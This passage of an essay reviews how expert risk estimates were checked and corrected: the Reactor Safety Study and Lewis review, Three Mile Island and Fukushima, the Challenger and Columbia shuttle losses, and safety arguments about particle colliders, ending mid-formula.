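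Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five either way. If that was right, the true frequency of a core melt lay between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### A congressman asks for a review

The team received about 90 letters on its draft, and critics disagreed about whether the study overstated or understated the risk. The regulatory staff, who would soon form the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thought the draft's accident probabilities were generally too pessimistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), attacked the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. The power companies' research institute, EPRI, later replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the numbers could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably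 too pessimistic. The public had little means of judging which of these opinions was right.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the regulator, held hearings in 1976. He objected mainly to the summary, which he thought had misled people about how certain and complete the findings were. In March 1977 he asked the regulator to have a group that included outsiders and critics write a new one. The commissioners refused to replace the summary but agreed to an independent review. Udall accepted this but insisted that the reviewers state clearly how accurate the study was and what its limits were.

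The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group of seven. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) lists the members' backgrounds and explains how they were chosen. Some had criticised the study, some had praised it and some had taken no position. The members included a manager from EPRI and a former head of the government's own reactor safety research. Saul Levine, who had run Rasmussen's study from day to day, helped Lewis draft the group's charter and propose its members. A month before the group reported, Robert Budnitz, one of the seven, became deputy director of the regulator's research office, which Levine had headed.

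This was a poor way to set up an independent review, because someone with a large stake in the study helped choose the people who would judge it. Lewis assured the regulator's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group, and the severity of the report makes that easy to believe.

### What the reviewers found

Lewis and colleagues called event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the regulator to use them more. They could not say whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because the study team had made errors in both directions. For instance, it had dealt inadequately with failures that share a common cause, but had also given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers were sure, however, that the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They considered a factor of five too small, but declined to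 offer a replacement in the time they had.

Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction in a reactor. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts.

1. As a lower bound, the team assumed that the rods failed independently, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².
2. As an upper bound, it assumed that in one case out of 100 when a rod failed, all three did, which gives 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.
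3. It then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together, and got 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The bounds were a million times apart, and there was no evidence that the true value was midway between them on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than that midpoint. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate based on experience. Engineers at a German reactor had once found that a badly cured coating had disabled the relays in its shutdown system. Counting that one case against 659 reactor-years of operation gave a failure rate for the whole system four to five times higher than the study's.

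The reviewers also examined how Rasmussen's team had treated a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

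Few outsiders could have found such faults. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even specialists struggled to trace a calculation through it. Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable". Most people competent to review it worked in the reactor industry, where, they wrote, "there were surely some inhibitions". The team had not responded even to simple criticism, such as reviewers' frequent suggestion that the summary's graphs be labelled "early fatalities".

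### The regulator's retreat, and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Three years later, at a public meeting in December, the commissioners discussed the review with their staff, including Levine, as recorded in *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1978). The chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress their decision on 18 January 1979. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They still supported wider use of the method, and told their staff to find out how far past licensing decisions had depended on the study's figures.

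Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should have, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity got out.

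Rasmussen's team had identified three important sources of risk: disturbances that require a shutdown, small losses of coolant, and human error. The accident at Three Mile Island combined all three, although the team had not singled out that exact sequence of events and neither plant it studied was of the same make. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect the team's finding about these risks. The regulator began to apply the finding after the accident. Rejecting the whole study because its total risk estimate was unreliable would have meant losing this warning too.

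The accident was weaker evidence about the total frequency of melts. At a frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years that the reviewers cited was about 3 per cent. At 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the team's range, it was about 15 per cent.

### Fukushima: an estimate that stayed inside the company

Lewis and colleagues also listed events that could disable many safety systems at once, including tsunamis. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. A government panel of seismologists had assumed that a great tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench offshore. When TEPCO's engineers applied that assumption in 2008, they calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers treated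 the result as hypothetical, asked a society of civil engineers to study the question, and built no new sea defences.

TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of around 14 metres flooded the site. The water disabled the electrical equipment and nearly all the backup generators. Several separate cooling systems depended on them, and three cores melted.

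The regulator had neglected a published warning before the accident at Three Mile Island, whereas the best estimate before Fukushima was held inside the company, and no outsider who might have acted on it saw it in time. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The industry had resisted stricter rules, and regulators who relied on its expertise had let it do so. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

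Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both regulated and promoted it until Congress abolished the agency. Separating the two jobs does not guarantee independence, as Levine's part in choosing the reviewers shows. But Udall got an outside review of the American estimate before a serious accident, whereas Japan's parliament appointed its commission after one.

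### What three accidents can show

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time melted a large part of at least one core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect one such accident, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. This suggests that his figure was too low for the world as a whole, but does not refute it. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, we would expect five accidents, so three would not be surprising.

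The record is far harder to reconcile with the older belief that a melt was a one-in-a-million event. If that were true, the chance of three or more accidents would be less than 1 in 700,000. A long enough record can therefore show that an estimate is far too low, even though it cannot settle a dispute between moderate ones. Three accidents are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any average rate from about 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 32,000.

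Even the number of accidents is debatable. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the three at Fukushima shared a cause, so they can't count as independent evidence. Including smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the total. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that Rasmussen never studied. The United States has had one of the three major accidents in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time would be about one in five. An average over old and new designs in many countries also doesn't give the risk at any particular plant.

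Analysts therefore still depend on their trees for individual plants, and they have kept adding to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 estimates for five American plants included failures that specialists had understood less well in 1975, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. The commission's analysts advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year because of the method's remaining uncertainties.

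### A judgement that lay people could use

The public still had to rely on experts after Lewis's group finished its review. All seven members had technical backgrounds, but they admitted that none specialized in human error, so they had to take other people's advice on a subject that mattered so much at Three Mile Island. They also did not produce a better estimate of the total risk. Udall, a layman in Congress, could see that the summary sounded too certain and had enough authority to make the regulator answer for it, though he could not have found the mistake about the control rods.

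The reviewers' main conclusion, that the estimate was much less certain than it looked, was simple enough to explain on television, as Lewis did in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. A legislator who had never seen a fault tree could act on that conclusion. It was reasonable to use the study to decide which hazards deserved attention first, but not to approve a reactor because the study had ranked its risk with that of meteorites. The commissioners made the correction hard to miss by ordering their staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to stop giving out the summary without the review.

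## The space shuttle: two estimates a thousand times apart

Udall needed specialists to find the errors in the Reactor Safety Study, but anyone could have challenged NASA's official figure for the space shuttle with simple arithmetic. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that President Reagan appointed to investigate, chaired by William Rogers. Feynman's appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000.

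### Checking the managers' figure

At the managers' rate of one failure in 100,000 flights, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Even someone who knew nothing about rockets could have doubted that, and the record of earlier rockets gave more reason for doubt. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. A fairer rate for mature designs was perhaps 1 in 50. The shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets as boosters, so for the whole vehicle to meet the managers' rate, each booster could fail at most once in 200,000 flights, which would make it 4,000 times as reliable as a mature rocket.

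NASA officials replied that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets. They wrote in a 1985 safety analysis that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but this did not explain why the engineers themselves judged the risk to be so much higher.

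The engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. So managers were not the only ones who were optimistic about the engines. Estimates for the whole vehicle also varied. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists one early analysis that gave 1 in 35 and another that gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

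The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident could not settle the dispute, because both estimates made such a record likely. The loss of the 25th flight strongly favoured the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22 per cent if the engineers were right and 1 in 4,000 if the managers were, so a loss was nearly 900 times as likely on the engineers' estimate.

Feynman thought NASA could have learned this without losing a crew. A vehicle that fails once in 100 flights will usually have problems before it fails completely, and the shuttle had been having problems since its second flight.

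### How damage to the seals became acceptable

The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. Challenger was lost because the seals failed in one joint of the right booster, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Cause of the Accident*.

The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* traces the fault to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected the joints to tighten under pressure, but they opened in a test. Engineers at Marshall objected almost at once. In January 1979 they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable" in a memo to their superior, and investigators later found no reply.

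In November 1981, on the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring that the designers had never expected it to touch. NASA and Thiokol neither redesigned the joint nor grounded the shuttle. As more damage appeared, they increased the amount they considered acceptable. By 1984 they were relying on a calculation that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion.

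On another occasion, officials noted that gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. He added that the formula for predicting erosion was so rough that some of the measurements behind it were twice the predicted values.

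NASA did flag the problem through its formal safeguards. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, placed a constraint on further launches because of seal damage. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* records that the officials above him who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

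### The evening before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber would behave more like a brick than a sponge and be slow to fill the gap. Others on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. He had seen much more soot behind the seals after the 53°F flight than after one at 75°F, but someone objected that the warm flight had leaked too.

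The flight records contained stronger evidence than this comparison of two flights. Gas had damaged or heated the O-rings between booster segments on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Those seven included all four flights launched at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 250. All four cold flights also came after NASA raised the pressure of its leak test in early 1984, which probably blew holes in the protective putty. But even among the 15 flights after that change, the chance was only 1 in 91. People who looked only at the damaged flights would have missed this pattern, because they would not have seen that the undamaged flights all launched above 63°F. Even the full records could not show what would happen more than 20 degrees below any previous launch, which was the engineers' main worry.

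George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend the launch.

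Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that on the night before the launch its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would not work. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that they could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held the next morning. When evidence about a rare disaster is this thin, neither side can prove its case, so the decision depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof.

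The top officials never heard about the argument. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the conference.

### Schedule pressure or the normalisation of deviance

One explanation is that NASA was in a hurry. According to Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2*, the agency had once estimated that the shuttle would pay for itself within five or six years if it flew 30 times a year, but it flew only nine times in 1985, its busiest year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission had found NASA was cutting its safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights grew. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

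The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, the *normalisation of deviance*, in her 1996 book, which is the subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, and argued that it was tolerable. A formal review accepted their argument, and the next flight's safe return seemed to confirm it. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. On her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed that the joint was safe, so they were not knowingly risking the crew's lives.

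Much of the evidence supports her. The acceptance of damage began years before the cold launch, and engineers took part in it. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. NASA's booster project stopped logging erosion as an anomaly, so reports of it no longer reached senior managers through the usual system. But Marshall's own engineers had given warnings, so not everyone had stopped seeing the danger. Pressure to fly also affected at least some of the earlier decisions. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived its rule that such a part must have a backup. Two officials said NASA did this so the flight could go ahead, although the man who signed the waiver denied it.

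The two explanations, pressure and habit, fit together. Feynman thought that NASA could not keep to its schedule under its original safety criteria, so people changed the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". Pressure gave them a motive to accept a weak argument, and habit helps explain why they sincerely believed it. Punishing a manager who gambled might deter the next one, but it would do much less to correct a mistaken idea of what is normal, which the next manager would probably share.

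### The Rogers Commission

The commission had 120 days to establish the cause of the accident and recommend changes. Its mandate did not include punishing anyone. At first it oversaw NASA's own investigation. On 10 February, in a closed session, members learned that Thiokol had initially advised against the launch. After questioning those involved, they asked NASA to keep anyone who had taken part in the launch decision off its internal investigating teams, and began their own investigation. The Rogers Commission's *Commission Activities* lists more than 160 interviews and almost 6,300 documents. NASA and Thiokol still carried out many of the tests, but the commission brought in independent specialists to check them.

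Some of the most useful questions at the public hearings in late February required no engineering knowledge. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the launch reviews would show it, but the commissioners found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for the flight. Rogers, a lawyer, asked four senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, and each said no. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that after three days of testimony he called the procedure "clearly flawed".

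The commission's main findings concerned the booster and a launch decision made without the facts. Feynman's appendix, which Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* treats as a dissent, added that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the main engines. At first NASA required test engines to run for twice the time it would allow in service. Later it let turbine blades run for 1,375 seconds, the age at which inspectors had already found cracks. Feynman suggested that managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or had believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

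He did admire how NASA checked the flight software. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and treated any error as very serious. This showed that people inside NASA could check their colleagues' work rigorously. However, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

After the accident NASA redesigned the boosters, which reduced the estimated risk of losing a crew by about 40 per cent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. It also ordered a new estimate, which came out at 1 in 78 per flight (the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*). The commission that had questioned NASA's managers in public could not check whether they kept to the reforms, because *Executive Order 12546* (Reagan, 1986) had directed it to disband 60 days after delivering its report. Congress's auditors and others continued to review NASA.

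### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and punctured the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, much as it had treated the cracked turbine blades.

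In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and found that the agency had returned to the habits that led to the Challenger accident. Vaughan had worked with the board, so its findings were not wholly independent support for her theory.

The board called for an independent technical authority inside NASA that would set the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint himself.

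NASA set up a technical authority for safety in 2004. In the safety organisation's own *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, Johnson (2012) credits this reform with giving dissenters a better route of appeal and safety staff a clearer role in decisions about risk. Johnson also records that the safety organisation's funding had fluctuated in response to accidents and periods of success, so a long run of safe flights could weaken the people responsible for questioning the next one. Outside reviewers were less satisfied. In observations written before flights resumed in 2005 and published by SpaceRef, they complained that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the board's 15 conditions for flying again and missed chances to change how the agency behaved.

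### Two losses in 135 flights

The shuttle made its last flight in 2011, after 135 missions and two losses. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right throughout, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39 per cent. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

Even the engineers seem to have been far too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's safety office used 30 years of experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account that gives the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. Orr (2015) cites the study's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. By the newspaper's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one.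 The chance of losing no more than that was about one in four, so the crews may have been lucky, though the estimate could also be somewhat too high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell significantly only after the accidents exposed those causes.

John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the figure of 1 in 10. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight, using the kind of method Rasmussen had applied to reactors, would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. But that would still have put the risk at about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure.

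## Particle colliders and the proposal that judges examine the experts

Physicists who judge whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth argue from theory and from what similar collisions in space have done to the Moon and the stars. They have no failures to count, whereas NASA had damaged seals and failed rockets to learn from. They have argued about two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France, belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and produced its first collisions in 2009.

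No serious critic thought a disaster was likely. But the first published argument that colliders were safe contained clear mistakes, and when objectors went to court, no judge considered the merits of their objections.

### Strangelets and microscopic black holes

Atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter which also contained a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Physicists call a small lump of this matter a *strangelet*. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an odd but harmless atom, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb nearby nuclei. If it then captured electrons until it was negative again, it could keep growing. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe the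 worst case, in which the whole Earth becomes a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that this could happen only if strange matter were stable, lumps of it small enough for a collider to make could last, a collision produced such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely. Physicists compare making a strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace.

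The fear of black holes depends on a different speculation. According to Einstein's theory, gravity between two particles is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. But in some newer theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, so the Large Hadron Collider might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, but nobody has directly observed a black hole evaporating. One that failed to evaporate might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

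### The evidence from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them have hit the Earth with at least the energy of a collision in CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the collider's two largest detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand such experiments.

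The survival of the Earth and the Moon under cosmic rays is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it looks, because the two kinds of collision can leave debris moving at very different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, and the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the debris may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up as it passed through lunar rock, and a fast black hole with no electric charge could pass straight through the Earth. Slow ones made in a collider could stay in the Earth and grow.

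For black holes, the missing evidence comes from white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, those black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs long before the stars reached their known ages. For strangelets, Dar and colleagues considered collisions between two cosmic rays in open space. A small share of these are almost exactly head-on and would leave slow debris, as collisions in a collider do.

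### Safe for 500 million years

The public argument began in July 1999, when Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether the Brookhaven collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a black hole was not credible, but he called the production of strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He also said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the American law professor Eric Johnson. Newspapers took up the story. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported on 23 July that Brookhaven had said in a press release that there was "no chance" of disaster.

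That same month the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the question. All four, including Wilczek, had research grants from the Department of Energy, which was paying for the collider. Brookhaven National Laboratory announced their favourable verdict in October, in a release that also reported its celebration of the collider's commissioning.

Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, had meanwhile produced their own calculation.

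1. Strangelets made in space would drift into the gas that forms stars. If each suitable collision between heavy nuclei had a chance *p* of making one, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them on average.
2. A strangelet would consume its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so *p* can be at most about 10⁻¹⁹.
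3. The Brookhaven collider would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. The chance of disaster is therefore at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 500 million, per year.

They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but their figures did not support this. At a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, the collider would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. Kent, who also examined the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, told them so in January 2000. If their assumptions held, they had shown that the risk over the planned ten years was no more than 1 in 50 million.

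### "A comfortable margin of error"

Marburger's committee made a similar mistake with the Moon. Iron is common in cosmic rays and on the lunar surface, and iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times. The Brookhaven collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. How reassuring the Moon's survival is depends on whether a slower collision, or one between lighter nuclei, is as likely to make a strangelet as the collisions at Brookhaven. The committee calculated the highest risk compatible with the Moon's survival under several assumptions.

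| Lunar collisions accepted as a substitute | Limit in first version | Limit in revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, at Brookhaven's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

In the first version, the committee wrote that the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public by saying this about a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth.

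He later guessed how it had happened. If a catastrophe at Brookhaven were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival seems like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of escaping. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is hardly evidence at all against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

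After Kent's criticism, the committee refined its calculations, dropped the comforting phrases and stated that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It also admitted that the Moon's survival set no limit on the risk if strangelets came only from gold-like nuclei at Brookhaven's full energy. The supernova argument would fail too if a strangelet lasted long enough to start growing on Earth but decayed before it could reach a forming star. Busza and colleagues conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

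The physicists' main defence was that they had never needed such a limit, because a disaster would require all the theoretical obstacles to fail together. For one representative dangerous strangelet, they estimated the chance of making it during the collider's lifetime at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, using a model that they thought greatly overestimated it. They also objected to worst-case analysis, because a critic can always add another odd assumption. This is a reasonable defence of the collider, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that the loopholes didn't affect the theoretical arguments. But in the first version, the physicists had also told readers that cosmic rays alone gave "ample reassurance".

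Few of those readers would have learned of the change. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek permission again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. Kent himself had mistakenly doubled the committee's weakest limit, an error he corrected in 2015 after a query from Johnson, a lawyer.

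### How small a risk is small enough

Kent's larger complaint was that nobody had decided in advance what risk would be acceptable. He multiplied each limit on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 1 in 50 million allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the committee's weakest revised limit allowed 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste capped the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before counting future generations.

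Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists at CERN, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population. Kent's figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit. The objection would be fair if it were a prediction, but Kent accepted that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He was asking whether the limit alone should reassure anyone, as the physicists had claimed, and the multiplication is sound for that purpose.

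Some officials at both laboratories considered another standard, which would accept an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that everyone will die of something within 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that those deaths were few by comparison. He allowed that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but the physicists had called the risk negligible rather than make that argument.

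### CERN's changing reasons

The conclusion about black holes stayed the same from 1999 to 2008, but the reasons for it changed twice.

In 1999 the Brookhaven committee argued that gravity was too weak for the laboratory's collider to form a black hole. It calculated that gravitational effects would be at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed, and called anything close to that strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Theories with extra dimensions undermined this argument. By 2001 some theorists, including Steven Giddings, were proposing that the Large Hadron Collider might be a black hole factory.

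CERN's first safety group reported in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate almost immediately. This argument depended on Hawking radiation, which no one had observed, and two physicists had already suggested using colliders to test whether Hawking was right. Critics asked how the safety of an experiment could rest on a theory that the experiment might refute.

Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano set out the third argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), and Ellis and colleagues used it in CERN's official review. They still expected black holes to decay, and pointed out that anything made by colliding particles should be able to turn back into particles, even without Hawking's effect. But they also asked what would happen if black holes were stable. Stable black holes would most probably carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the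 Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and billions would have built up inside both without doing any visible harm. If stable black holes were uncharged, either they would grow too slowly to damage the Earth for billions of years, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars.

The case against strangelets also improved. Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller for lead collisions at CERN, which puts the ceiling on the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. By 2008, running Brookhaven's collider had itself produced better evidence that it was safe. Particles came out of the collisions in the proportions expected from a very hot furnace. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron nuclei in size, fitted the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei, which supported the committee's use of iron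 on the Moon as evidence.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the shifting reasons as a warning sign. It also quotes John Ellis, the first author of CERN's review, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that the result of the safety reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". His remark makes it hard to call the reviews an open inquiry. But the 2008 argument depends much less on untested theory than the earlier ones did, and physicists might not have developed it if outsiders had accepted the 2003 report.

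### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues used CERN's case to show how much that assumption can matter. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

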